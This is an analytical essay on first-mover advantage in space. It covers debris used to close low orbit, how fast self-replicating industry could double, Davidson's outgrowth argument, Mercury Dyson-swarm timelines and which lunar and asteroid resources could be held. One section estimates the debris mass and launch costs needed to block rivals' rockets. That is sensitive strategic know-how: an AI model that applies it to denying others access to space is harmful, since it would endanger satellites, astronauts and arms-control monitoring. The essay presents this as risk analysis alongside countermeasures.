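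Debris would make low orbit useless for satellites long before it blocked rockets. At 500,000 times today's danger, E is 0.25, so about 78% of rockets would get through and each successful launch would cost about 28% more than now, not counting lost cargo. By Moorhouse's estimate, the same debris would hit a typical satellite hard enough to destroy it about 100 times a year, so the satellite would last only a few days.

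Losing the satellites would still be serious. Moorhouse worries most about those that detect missile launches and check compliance with arms-control treaties, because a country that could no longer see an attack coming might be more tempted to strike first. A 22% chance of losing the rocket would also stop nearly all crewed flights. *Space Environment and Debris* (2025), a review of ways to protect spacecraft, calls safe passage through low orbit crucial for astronauts going to the Moon and beyond. An actor that sent only robots could accept the losses and build more rockets, though any rocket destroyed on the way up could add debris.

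Moorhouse's allowance for heavier traffic is less extreme than it looks. Multiplying 45,000 tonnes by 50 gives 2.25 million tonnes, compared with nearly 15,000 tonnes in orbit now, but a million Starmind satellites would come to 3 million tonnes. That assumes a mass of 3,000 kg each, which Lewis attributes to SpaceX. Moorhouse estimates that about a million tonnes of debris, in the worst sizes and at the worst altitudes, would make launches unfeasible for rockets without better protection. His estimate that 78% would get through 2.25 million tonnes is more optimistic because it starts from real satellites, which survive most hits, while the million-tonne limit treats every hit as fatal.

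### How much debris would it take to close the route?

Someone could also put debris into orbit deliberately, without waiting for a cascade. Moorhouse calculates how much debris this would take, assuming that every fragment is the most dangerous size and every hit is fatal. For M kilograms of debris, he gets E ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ × M, so reaching E = 100 would take about 5.8 × 10⁸ kg.

The note converts this to 58,000 tons instead of 580,000 tonnes, so the masses, numbers of flights and costs calculated from that figure should all be ten times larger. The table uses Moorhouse's assumptions of 150 tonnes per Starship flight and $1,000 per kilogram.

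| Expected fatal hits per launch | Chance of getting through | Mass in the note | Corrected mass | Flights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 22,000 | 6,000 tons | 59,000 tonnes | About 390 | $59 billion |
| 100 | Practically zero | 60,000 tons | 590,000 tonnes | About 3,900 | $590 billion |

The smaller mass is about four times the mass of everything now in Earth orbit, and the larger is about 40 times. All the payloads launched in 2024 totaled only about 2,000 tonnes. Moorhouse expects launch prices to fall to roughly 2% of today's level in 15 years, which would lower the corrected costs to about $1.2 billion and $12 billion. His formula therefore no longer supports his statement that an actor could probably close the route for less than $1 billion before 2040, although many states could still afford $1.2 billion.

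The corrected figures are also rough. In the formula, the rocket crosses 1,000 km of debris, but the estimate for today uses 5,000 km (500 seconds at a relative speed of 10 km per second). Using 5,000 km in both would cut the masses to a fifth. Moorhouse's pessimistic assumptions have a larger effect in the opposite direction. He thinks the real mass needed would be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger, even if nobody improved their rockets.

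No one has the capacity to launch the larger of the two masses today, but someone might after an industrial explosion. Replacing 200,000 three-tonne Starmind satellites a year would require launching 600,000 tonnes annually. An operator with that capacity could launch the larger mass in about a year. The main obstacles would then be other countries and better-protected rockets.

### Would shielding work?

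Launching more rockets would not be a practical way to get through very dense debris. For an even chance that one rocket got through, rivals would need about 15,000 launches if E were 10, and about 2 × 10^43 if E were 100.

Shielding works much better because it reduces E. A shield that stopped 99% of otherwise fatal hits would reduce E from 100 to 1, raising the chance of success from practically zero to e^(−1), or 37%. Stopping 99.9% would raise it to 90%. An attacker could respond with ten times as much debris, but the rival could offset this by improving its shield so that a tenth as many hits get through. Moorhouse thinks it more likely than not that the rockets would eventually get past the debris.

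The usual design is a Whipple shield, which has a thin outer sheet, a gap and a thicker inner wall. A fragment 1 cm across, moving at 10 km per second, carries about as much energy as 24 grams of TNT. The pressure of hitting the outer sheet shatters or vaporizes the fragment. The remains spread out as they cross the gap, so the inner wall receives many weak blows over a wide area instead of a single strong one. Moorhouse calculates that with a 20 cm gap, the remains would hit an area about 100 times as large as the original fragment.

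He concludes that the inner wall would need 0.66 cm of aluminium, but he leaves out the fragment's mass. Including it gives about 0.8 cm. Covering an entire Falcon 9 to that thickness would take around 13 tonnes of aluminium, compared with the rocket's weight of about 30 tonnes without fuel. The shielding needed would weigh much less than that, because tank walls are already about 0.5 cm thick and the first stage drops away well below most of the debris. The upper stage and cargo still need protection, and each kilogram added there reduces the cargo the rocket can carry by a kilogram.

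Whipple shields also have limits. Below about 3 km per second, a fragment may stay in one piece and punch through the inner wall. Most debris would hit a climbing rocket faster than that, but if the shield failed to break the fragments up, stopping them would take a solid wall 4.6 cm thick, which would weigh about 75 tonnes for a whole Falcon 9. A fragment twice as wide needs a wall nearly three times as thick. The shields also can't cover a rocket's engine nozzles.

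The International Space Station is encouraging evidence that shielding works. Small debris has hit it often during more than two decades of continuous occupation, but it is still in use. However, it orbits at about 400 km, where Moorhouse guesses that exposure to debris is 10 to 100 times lower than for most satellites. The station has also moved more than 40 times to avoid larger objects, and its crews can make repairs. A rocket on its way up can't dodge debris or be repaired. Its operators can choose a launch time that avoids tracked objects, but they can't plan around fragments too small to track.

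### Decay, cleanup and detection

The small fragments that would threaten a rocket most also tend to fall soonest, because air drag slows them more than large ones. At 500 km, fragments of 1 to 5 mm last days to months, according to Moorhouse. Fragments last longer at higher altitudes, but an attacker trying to keep the whole route closed would have to keep replacing the lower debris. If the replacements came from Earth, the attacker's own rockets would have to fly into the debris. Rockets with good enough shields could do this, but rivals could build similar ones.

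As with weapons tests, the debris would also endanger the attacker's own satellites and those of its allies. The route to space has no chokepoint that a country could close to some spacecraft and keep open to others.

Cleanup is better at preventing a cascade than at reopening a closed route. ClearSpace, a company described in *Space Sustainability* (2026), plans to remove large, long-lived objects from orbit. This should help slow a cascade, since ESA attributes most of the long-term risk to spent rocket stages and dead satellites. It would do little about millions of tiny fragments, which nobody could catch one by one. Moorhouse mentions proposals for nets and lightweight foams, but no one has shown that they would work on the scale required.

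Detection looks more promising because an attacker would have to launch so much material. Satellite makers and launch companies already check cargo carefully to prevent failures, and Moorhouse suggests adding international inspections like those for nuclear material. Even without inspections, hundreds or thousands of heavy flights that put no useful satellites into orbit would be very hard to explain. An attacker might therefore give up on secrecy and launch as much as possible before anyone could respond. Inspections would help less against this, though they might give earlier warning.

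### Leaving first and closing the route

The most important scenario for first-mover advantage combines debris with a head start. An actor would first send out the machines needed for self-sustaining off-Earth industry. Moorhouse uses the philosopher Toby Ord's word "totipotent" for a system that could eventually achieve anything humanity on Earth could. The part of the actor still on Earth would then fill low orbit with debris, and the off-Earth industry would grow without competition until nobody could challenge it.

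Moorhouse doubts this would work. Other countries would probably see the launches and try to stop them, and launch sites are hard to hide and easy to sabotage. They could also send their own craft while the route was still open. These craft wouldn't need to be self-sustaining or match the leader's industry, because they would only have to delay the leader until more craft could follow. Filling orbit with debris would also give almost every country a reason to join a coalition against the attacker.

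Moorhouse adds that an attacker able to hold off the rest of the world while it closed the route could probably have taken control of the Earth without sending anything into space first. If the attacker couldn't hold them off, the coalition would defeat it and might lose only a little time. This argument is good but not conclusive. A state with nuclear weapons might be able to deter attacks on its launch sites for a year or two without being able to conquer anyone, so closing the route could be easier for it than ruling the Earth.

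In another version, the attacker blocks the route with debris launched from a base on the Moon. Rivals would find the base harder to attack, and leaving the Moon takes far less energy than leaving Earth. But Moorhouse considers this less practical than launching from Earth. Material was never scarce, and the attacker would still need a large fleet of vehicles to deliver it. The slower delivery methods he considers would also give other countries three to six months to respond.

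The faster the leader's machines could multiply, the less time debris would have to block rivals from leaving Earth. Small fragments in very low orbits would fall out of orbit within months, and rivals could meanwhile build better shields. A closure of a year or two could be decisive if the machines doubled in number every month, but it would achieve little if doubling took ten years.

Moorhouse did not study other ways of keeping rivals on the ground, such as shooting down rockets as they climb. He warns that some could be far more effective than debris. He also points out that an actor whose industry grew faster than everyone else's might not need to block anyone.

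## How large can a small head start become?

An actor whose industry doubled fast enough could leave its rivals far behind without attacking them or blocking their rockets. Such an industry would have to replicate itself from local materials. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes it by its seed mass and doubling time. The seed mass is the mass of the smallest factory that can make what it needs to grow. The doubling time is how long the factory takes to double its mass, energy production and output of machines. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would weigh about 100 million tonnes after twenty years.

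Suppose two actors start with identical seeds and the same doubling time T, but one starts earlier by a lead L. While both keep doubling, the size of the leader's industry relative to the follower's is

R = 2^(L/T)

Now suppose both build their machines from the same finite resource, such as the metal in a group of asteroids, until none is left. The leader ends up with a share of R/(1 + R). With a lead of one year, the results are:

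| Doubling time | Leader's size relative to follower's | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.07 | 52% |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 59% |
| 1 year | 2 | 67% |
| 3 months | 16 | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 | 99.98% |

A year's lead can give almost no advantage or an almost total one, depending on how many doublings fit into it. A follower starting a year late could catch up by sending a bigger seed. With a one-year doubling time, it would need 200 tonnes instead of 100. With a one-month doubling time, it would need about 410,000 tonnes, roughly 200 times the mass of all the payloads launched in 2024.

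The formula assumes that latecomers use the same machines as the leader, which favors the leader. Suppose the leader's machines double every 12 months, and a rival starts a year later with a better design that doubles every nine. The rival catches up three years after it starts, when each industry has grown only 16-fold. The leader could prevent this if it could obtain the better design and switch to it.

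### How fast could industry double?

The best-documented estimate is for industry on Earth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, could also control robots well enough to replace physical labour. He then takes US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, substitutes robots and chips for workers, and calculates how fast the economy could expand if it reinvested everything it made.

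Physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If half the output went to people instead of new machines, doubling would take 20 months. The calculation doesn't depend on new science, because the economy grows by making more workers, which today's economy can't do. Binder points out that with yearly doubling, a two-year head start means four times the production.

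Growth would be slower at first. Autonomous robots and the machine tools needed to build them are scarce, so Binder expects the economy's total production to take several years to double for the first time. A rival that noticed the boom in its first years would therefore have fallen less far behind than the yearly figure implies.

More advanced technology could shorten the doubling time. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system meant to reproduce quickly. Its panels last one year instead of 25, so they need far less material. Including the factories and construction delays, the system could double in ten days to a month. This limit applies only to energy, and Binder thinks chips, robots and vehicles might take longer because their supply chains are more complex.

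Nobody has comparable data for the Moon, where industry would have no air, oceans, roads or existing suppliers. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) models a lunar industry in which each generation of machines makes the next, with two years per generation. Each modeled 3D printer makes half a kilogram of hardware an hour, or about 4.4 tonnes a year running continuously. The model shows that exponential growth is possible under a wide range of assumptions, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the machines.

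Researchers also disagree about whether AI would cause explosive growth on Earth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine counterarguments and found most of them unlikely to settle the question. It concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted, partly because of physical bottlenecks in production.

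### Growth that speeds up

With exponential growth at the same rate, the leader stays a fixed number of times larger than the follower. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers a kind of growth that widens the gap in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post he calls speculative and tentative. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which makes more output. Together with existing feedback from technology and investment, this could make the growth rate itself rise. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

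Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y is output, Y₀ is initial output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

If k = 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the larger economy begins by growing at 2% a year and the smaller at 1%. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 years, and 51 times after 49 years. In year 50 the equation gives it infinite output, so something has to stop this kind of growth before then.

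The smaller country is always exactly 50 years behind on the same curve. But the leader gets more and more done in each 50-year period, so a constant lead in time can become a growing lead in power.

It's unclear which kind of growth would apply in space. Machines that only copy themselves grow exponentially, so the leader's proportional lead increases only if a larger industry also doubles faster, perhaps because it does more research. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

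### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Trade is the simplest reason to doubt that a small head start can become a large one. Countries that trade grow as a bloc, so if the United States had 25% of world output and cut itself off, the other 75% could outgrow it. Davidson replies that the leader needs more than half of world output before it separates. He finds it plausible that a leader could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. But half of world output is already a large advantage, so this reply weakens the case that a small head start is enough.

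No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialized firms in several countries, including ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. In Davidson's illustration, a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third, but a leader that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to get favourable terms. If its economy later doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover the loss.

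Davidson finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Others can copy what the leader has to invent, as China and Japan did during their rapid growth in the 20th century. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling AI services and robots abroad, at great cost to them. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most profitable if it helped run factories in places like Germany. The new robots would then be in Germany and would build the next generation there.

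The leader might still keep its technology to itself if it were unusually well coordinated. Davidson suggests that a small group that seized power could do this, or that an American-led bloc could extend its controls on chip exports to keep authoritarian countries behind. The leader could also be protected by its speed. If it were inventing things 100 times as fast as today and its rivals needed a year to take apart and copy each product, every copy would be far out of date. But rivals with good AI could also copy faster, so the leader would have to be well ahead in AI for speed to protect it.

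The last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to join the bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second reply is stronger, because ideological allies have often fallen out.

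A company would coordinate more easily than a country, but it would start with much less capital. In Davidson's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. Nine doublings would bring the company to $512 trillion, so if its monopoly lasted nine more months, it would need to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world in that time. Davidson at first thought this unlikely because he estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. He later called it more plausible because AI might improve a great deal through software alone before the physical build-out began.

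The leader in AI might not be the leader in industry. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, expect AI to direct human workers before robots can reproduce without human help. They discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one. A country with many factories and few obstacles to building more might double its industry sooner, even with slightly worse AI.

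### Making a temporary lead permanent

Space matters to Davidson's argument mainly because it could make a lead last. Suppose one country's technology gives it 90% of world output. Eventually it runs out of important things to invent, and others catch up. But if it claims 90% of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, it still has them after its technology becomes common. For this to work, its share of those resources doesn't have to exceed its share of world output.

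This claim is more modest than saying the winner takes everything. If a country with 60% of world output took 60% of the new resources, its relative position wouldn't improve. Davidson leaves open whether a country could take much more than its share. Other countries might resist because they could see that it would come to dominate them, though a believable promise to respect their sovereignty might reassure them.

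The size of the advantage depends partly on timing. If a country with 60% of world output sends 60% of the seeds and everyone starts at once, it ends up with 60% of the resource. If it starts a year early, it gets 75% with a one-year doubling time and more than 99.9% with a one-month doubling time. Its advantage over everyone else grows in proportion to its size, but doubles with each doubling time by which it starts ahead.

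The argument also assumes that the country can keep what it takes, which is a separate problem from reaching it first.

### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) contains the most detailed plan for a Dyson swarm, which would power the launch of probes to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilization could easily send such probes, which makes it more puzzling that no aliens have visited. They imagine humanity working together rather than racing, and they expect the necessary AI and self-replicating machines within "the next few millennia".

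Mercury is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Machines there would launch material into orbit around the Sun, and others would turn it into collectors that beamed power back to the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

- A third of the sunlight that reaches the collectors becomes usable power on Mercury.
- The first power comes from one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface.
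- A tenth of the power lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost.
- Making collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's material is suitable.

"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet's mass removed in the last four years. On the paper's assumptions, each square kilometre of collectors could power the launch of enough material for about 135 more every year, but the new ones would take five years to start working. The swarm would therefore double about every eight and a half months once growth was steady. Going from one square kilometre to a complete shell takes about 55 doublings, so the swarm would cover only a small fraction of the shell for the first decades.

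The 31 years start when the technology is ready, not today. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how difficult it would be for that AI to develop something like a Dyson swarm. Epoch AI praises Armstrong and Sandberg's approach and wants researchers to repeat it with explicit assumptions about AI, but could name only one public example, Binder's solar power system.

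### What would starting late cost?

Stone's forum post on the three stages of competition (for the Earth, the Sun's energy and the stars) applies the Mercury model to rivals. Stone thinks construction of a swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060 and would then take 20 to 60 years. Stone describes this range as subjective opinion, based partly on an unpublished version of the model. The dates are no more certain than the post's odds for each stage.

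In Stone's model, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after some 36 years. If the swarm doubles every eight and a half months, a fivefold lead corresponds to a head start of about 20 months. The leader would have a commanding 83% of the two actors' combined energy, but the follower would still have an enormous amount of power.

Stone also estimates the cost of matching a leader that is already growing. After four years, the leader's collectors cover 80 times their original area, so a rival would need to start with 80 times the leader's initial investment. In Stone's example, a project that costs $500 million to start would then cost $40 billion to match. After five years, the multiple is 150. If the leader grew another 150-fold in the next five years, matching it would cost $11 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual output.

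The multiples are more useful than the dollar figures. One square kilometre of Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would weigh about 3,900 tonnes. If it had to come from Earth, launching it into low orbit at $1,000 a kilogram would alone cost nearly $4 billion. A rival starting four years late would need a seed eighty times as large to catch up, and launching that would cost more than $300 billion, roughly what Apollo cost in today's money. The United States or China could afford that if it felt threatened enough. If the late rival used a seed the same size as the original, it would end up with only about 1% of the total.

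Detection therefore matters a great deal. Stone suggests that a swarm builder could pose as an ordinary asteroid-mining company or work on the far side of the Sun from Earth, but he sees only about a 20% chance that anyone could hide this way, and then only briefly. The preparations would be even harder to hide, because the builder would first have to develop and launch most of the technology from Earth.

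Stone also understates one comparison, writing that 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would produce 700 million times as much energy as Earth. The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so 0.1% of it is 3.8 × 10²³ watts. The world uses about 18 terawatts, or 1.8 × 10¹³ watts, so the ratio is about 21 billion. With collectors that are one-third efficient, it is still 7 billion, ten times Stone's figure.

But 0.1% of the Sun's output is only about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Comparing it with that sunlight is a fairer measure of what space adds, because rivals on Earth could also build many more solar panels. By either measure, an actor would need only a small part of a swarm to have far more energy than everyone else combined. Stone is also right that reaching 0.1% would take about 80% of the construction time, because only ten doublings would remain.

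### Would rivals wait?

In a comment on Stone's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a one-year gap would be decisive, and that actors with the same technology would therefore not let one open. Anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, and would be racing to do so. Waiting a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century.

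This is a good reply to the idea that rivals would overlook the opportunity. It doesn't help rivals that understand the opportunity but lack the rockets or robots. Stone answered that a weaker country might put its resources into space while stronger ones competed on Earth. That seems possible if space industry looks like a bad investment for its first decade, as it would in the Mercury model.

Gaps of less than a year could also matter. If size doubles every month, a three-month lead makes the leader eight times as large as its rival and gives it 89% of a shared resource. Kokotajlo calculated that a billion-kilogram colony doubling every month could process a planet the size of Mercury in about four years, ignoring limits such as heat. His reply is therefore most reassuring if doubling takes a year or more, because rivals are unlikely to fall several years behind by choice.

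The other reply is that growth on Earth may decide the contest before anyone builds much in space. Binder's figures suggest that solar panels over all the Earth's land might supply 6,000 terawatts, about 330 times the world's current power use. Growing from current use to that level would take a little more than eight doublings, or less than a decade at one doubling a year.

Waste heat could set a lower ceiling. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that growing computation releases more and more of it, and that the Earth has little margin to absorb it. If reactors produced 1,200 terawatts, nearly 70 times today's total, they would add heat equal to about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, nearly as strong a push on the climate as all human influence so far. Solar panels would add much less heat, since most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway.

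Eight doublings would be enough for a leader to win with better weapons or technology, so the contest could well end on Earth. They would help less if the leader relied on growth alone. If both sides doubled in size every year, a leader with a one-year head start would be twice as large as its rival until it filled its own land, and then the rival would catch up. Space would let the leader keep growing, so a lead on Earth might last only if its holder used it to expand into space.

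### What could slow growth in space?

Heat is a serious problem for the Mercury plan. If all the Sun's power reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to be about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, according to *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a personal blog post. Rock melts at around 2,000 kelvin, and even the most heat-resistant materials melt at about 4,000.

At 2,000 kelvin, the planet's surface could shed only about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, less than a millionth of the Sun's output. If every joule spent on lifting material produced another joule of heat, dismantling the planet at that temperature would take about 850 years. At 4,000 kelvin, it would take about 50. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the power goes into lifting, so their version could take up to nine times as long.

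But a swarm might not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors average 3.9 kg per square metre. If they were 1,000 times lighter, a complete swarm would use about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Lifting that material would take less than two years at 2,000 kelvin, or up to 13 years if only a tenth of the energy went into lifting, as they assume. The blog post leaves open whether such thin sheets would hold their shape. It also suggests mining asteroids, which would shed heat more easily because they are scattered and have weak gravity. The heat limit therefore rules out the 31-year schedule for dismantling Mercury, but not building a swarm of another design quickly.

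A limit like this would also help the follower, because once the leader's growth is steady instead of exponential, the follower can close the gap if it is still doubling elsewhere.

Rare materials could slow growth in a similar way. Binder calculates that his solar design would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at about 100 terawatts, and tin at about 1,000 terawatts. The lower figure is only a few doublings above today's world power use. Iodine could come from seawater, and other panel designs might avoid caesium. In space, an actor would have to find each scarce element on a body it could mine, or use a substitute.

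Chips may be the hardest parts to make locally. Suppose a lunar factory makes 99% of its own mass and imports the last 1% from Earth. If all 2,000 tonnes of payload launched in 2024 had been those parts, delivered to the Moon, they would have supported 200,000 tonnes of new machinery. A factory that already weighed 200,000 tonnes could double that year, but with the same imports it would grow by only half the next year and a third the year after. Exponential growth would stop until Earth launched more parts or the factory could make them itself.

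In the slower case of the 2016 lunar model, the industry stays near 100 tonnes until it can make everything it needs, which keeps launch costs down. During that time the leader gains little from its head start, and a rival can still catch up by landing a similar amount of equipment. The leader also can't yet fill low orbit with debris without cutting off its own supplies.

On Earth, the hardware for automated industry is getting cheaper. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and that Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. But current robots are still learning jobs like folding laundry and assembling boxes, and Binder says today's AI is not close to AGI.

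Manufacturing beyond Earth is at a much earlier stage. Between 2021 and 2023, an experiment on the Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere. In 2023, a NASA probe brought back about 120 grams of the asteroid Bennu, and Blue Origin announced that it had made solar cells from imitation lunar soil in a laboratory on Earth. In 2024, a printer on the International Space Station made its first metal parts, using metal from Earth. These projects cover separate steps that a self-replicating factory would have to perform, but none produced a machine that could make another.

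## Which resources beyond Earth could one actor take and hold?

An actor that reaches a resource first still has to keep others away. This is easiest when the resource is small, has no good substitute and lies behind a chokepoint, a place that rivals have to pass through. Iran can threaten the world's oil supply because so many tankers leave the Persian Gulf through the narrow Strait of Hormuz. Most resources in space are vast and can be approached from any direction, so they are much harder to hold. The clearest exception is at the Moon's poles.

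### Ice and sunlight on the Moon

Most of the Moon is too big for anyone to monopolize. Its surface covers 38 million square kilometres, as much as Africa and Australia combined, and almost any shovelful contains oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium. A company that mined an area the size of London would barely reduce its rivals' choice of ground.

Water ice is scarcer. The Moon's axis is tilted by only 1.5 degrees, so the Sun stays near the horizon at the poles, and some crater floors there have had no direct sunlight for billions of years. These areas are cold enough to keep ice. They cover about 30,000 square kilometres across both poles, an area the size of Belgium. In 2009 NASA crashed a rocket stage into one of them, in Cabeus crater, and found that water made up roughly 6% of the material thrown up by the impact.

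Nobody knows how typical Cabeus is. But if 1% of the shadowed ground had 5% ice in its top metre, that 1% would contain about 24 million tonnes of ice, enough to supply 100,000 tonnes a year for 240 years. An actor that wanted to deprive its rivals of ice would have to guard many craters at both poles.

Good sunlight is confined to much smaller areas. Night lasts about two weeks on most of the Moon, which is very hard on solar-powered machines. Near the poles, a few ridges and crater rims are high enough to be sunlit for 80 to 90% of the year, with nights of a few days at most. People call them peaks of eternal light, although none is lit all the time. In 2016 the astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues estimated their total area at about one square kilometre. Some of the best are near Shackleton, a crater 21 km wide beside the south pole, where a base could have steady power on high ground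 and perhaps ice in the shadows below.

Elvis and his colleagues imagined a solar telescope that would sit on one of these peaks and work only if nobody disturbed it. Its operator could ask everyone to stay away for the sake of science, and would then have the peak to itself without claiming ownership. A safety zone around a power station could have the same effect.

An early arrival near a lunar pole could also spoil a site for others without weapons, by blocking their sunlight with its own solar panels. The Sun there circles close to the horizon, so panels have to stand upright, and a panel 10 metres high casts a shadow at least 380 metres long on level ground. One panel 10 metres wide would shade a neighbour 200 metres away for only about six hours a month, as the Sun passed behind it, but a continuous row along a ridge would block much more of the neighbour's light.

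But the ridges can't supply much power. A row of panels 10 metres high and a kilometre long would produce about 3.4 megawatts facing the Sun, if its cells converted a quarter of the light. That would be enough for a large base but not for an industrial explosion. Rivals could also build taller masts or use nuclear power instead. In 2025 NASA set a goal of putting a 100-kilowatt reactor on the Moon by 2030, and China and Russia are planning a power station for their own base. The ridges could therefore give their first occupant a real advantage for a decade or so, and a smaller one after that.

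### Who will get to the lunar south pole first?

The United States has the earlier target date for landing people on the Moon, 2028. Artemis II flew four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Artemis III will test future lander operations in low Earth orbit in 2027 (NASA, 2026). Its crew will practise docking with landers from both SpaceX and Blue Origin, and NASA will then choose one for the 2028 landing. Jared Isaacman, who runs NASA, said the race with China would be "much closer than it ever needed to be" (ABC News, *NASA adopting Apollo's urgency to build a moon base and land astronauts*, 2026).

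NASA plans to build its base near the Moon's south pole through a series of crewed and uncrewed missions (Baird, 2026, *Moon Base*). The date depends on what counts as a base. *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (ABC News, 2026) gives 2032 for a permanent human presence, while *China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 mission to find water on the moon* (Kovac, 2026) gives 2036 for a colony.

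China's search for lunar ice has been delayed. Its Chang'e 7 probe was due to leave for Shackleton on 24 August 2026, but the space agency called off the launch, probably because of a typhoon. Kovac reports that the probe won't fly until at least 2027. CNA's *China hunts for lunar ice in one of solar system's coldest places* (2026) calls Chang'e 7 China's most technologically complex lunar mission so far.

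China still plans to land people on the moon by 2030. According to Fan and Li's *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* (2026), one Long March 10 rocket will send a lander to lunar orbit and another will follow with three astronauts, two of whom will go down to the surface. Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026) reported that the Long March 10 still had to make a technical test flight in late November 2026. China and Russia hope to start building their moon base in 2031.

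If both schedules hold, the American lead will be about two years. Kovac writes that arriving first matters because the land is so precious. This is true of a few ridges, where two years would be enough to occupy the best spots. It is less true of the ice, because neither country has yet found a deposit it knows how to mine, and the first to land could easily choose the wrong crater.

### Lagrange points can be bypassed

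A Lagrange point is a place where a spacecraft can keep its position relative to two larger bodies, such as the Earth and the Moon, using very little fuel. Each pair of bodies has five. One of the Earth–Moon points lies between the two, about 58,000 km from the Moon. Another lies about 65,000 km beyond the Moon's far side. China stationed a satellite there in 2018 to relay signals to and from a lander that had no direct line of sight to the Earth.

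These points are good places for relays, telescopes, fuel depots and sensors that watch traffic. Some fuel-saving routes to the Moon also pass near them, so on a map they look like straits.

Spacecraft can go around them, though, as the Apollo missions did. The slow routes take three or four months instead of about three days, and save perhaps 150 metres per second of Δv. With an exhaust speed of 4 km per second, a spacecraft that took a direct route would need only about 4% more mass at departure, so no one could charge much of a toll for using the slow routes.

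A guard also could not easily block the Lagrange points themselves. Spacecraft usually fly around a point in a wide loop, which leaves plenty of room for others. The James Webb Space Telescope goes up to 800,000 km from its point, about twice the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Three of the five points are also unstable, so a guard there would have to correct its course every few weeks.

Nearly all space operations have stayed in a few kinds of orbit close to the Earth, according to Pennington (2026) in *Understanding Space Frontier Areas*, so for now there is little traffic further out to block. Some of the experts Pennington interviewed about these more distant regions stressed near-term security, while others stressed economic benefits much later. A surveillance satellite at a Lagrange point could be useful soon under the first view, but neither view implies that an actor there could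 block others from passing.

### Asteroids are plentiful, but the convenient ones are few

The asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter has more than a million bodies over a kilometre wide. Each weighs about a billion tonnes or more, and a 100-tonne seed factory would have to double 23 times to use up a billion tonnes. Even a leader that took a thousand asteroids would leave its rivals with more than they could use for many years.

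The asteroid belt contains many bodies, but Ceres alone has more than a third of its mass. Ceres also has about as much surface area as Argentina, so the first actor to land there would no more control all of it than the first settlers in Buenos Aires controlled Patagonia.

Asteroids that come near the Earth are easier to reach, and an early actor might be able to monopolize those worth mining. Astronomers know of more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids. In a 2014 estimate that he called highly uncertain, Elvis calculated that only about ten were rich enough in platinum-group metals, large enough and close enough to mine at a profit. He counted only asteroids that a spacecraft could reach from low Earth orbit with a Δv of no more than 4.5 km per second. Raising the limit to 5.7 km per second gave about ten times as many.

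At an exhaust speed of 4 km per second, a spacecraft needs 35% more starting mass to achieve this extra Δv. A company that held the ten best asteroids would therefore have cheaper platinum than its rivals, but a modest improvement in rockets would make many more asteroids usable. Water is more common, and Elvis estimated that about 9,000 near-Earth asteroids, some only 18 metres wide, could supply it profitably.

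Timing might protect an early claim better than scarcity. The asteroids that take the least fuel to reach have orbits like the Earth's, so they line up with the Earth only rarely. Bennu, which a NASA probe sampled in 2020, goes around the Sun in 1.2 years and lines up with the Earth every six. For an asteroid with a period of 1.05 years, the wait is 21 years. A rival that missed the best launch date by a few months could take a route that needs more fuel or wait years for the next alignment. The first arrival would face the same choice if it needed spare parts.

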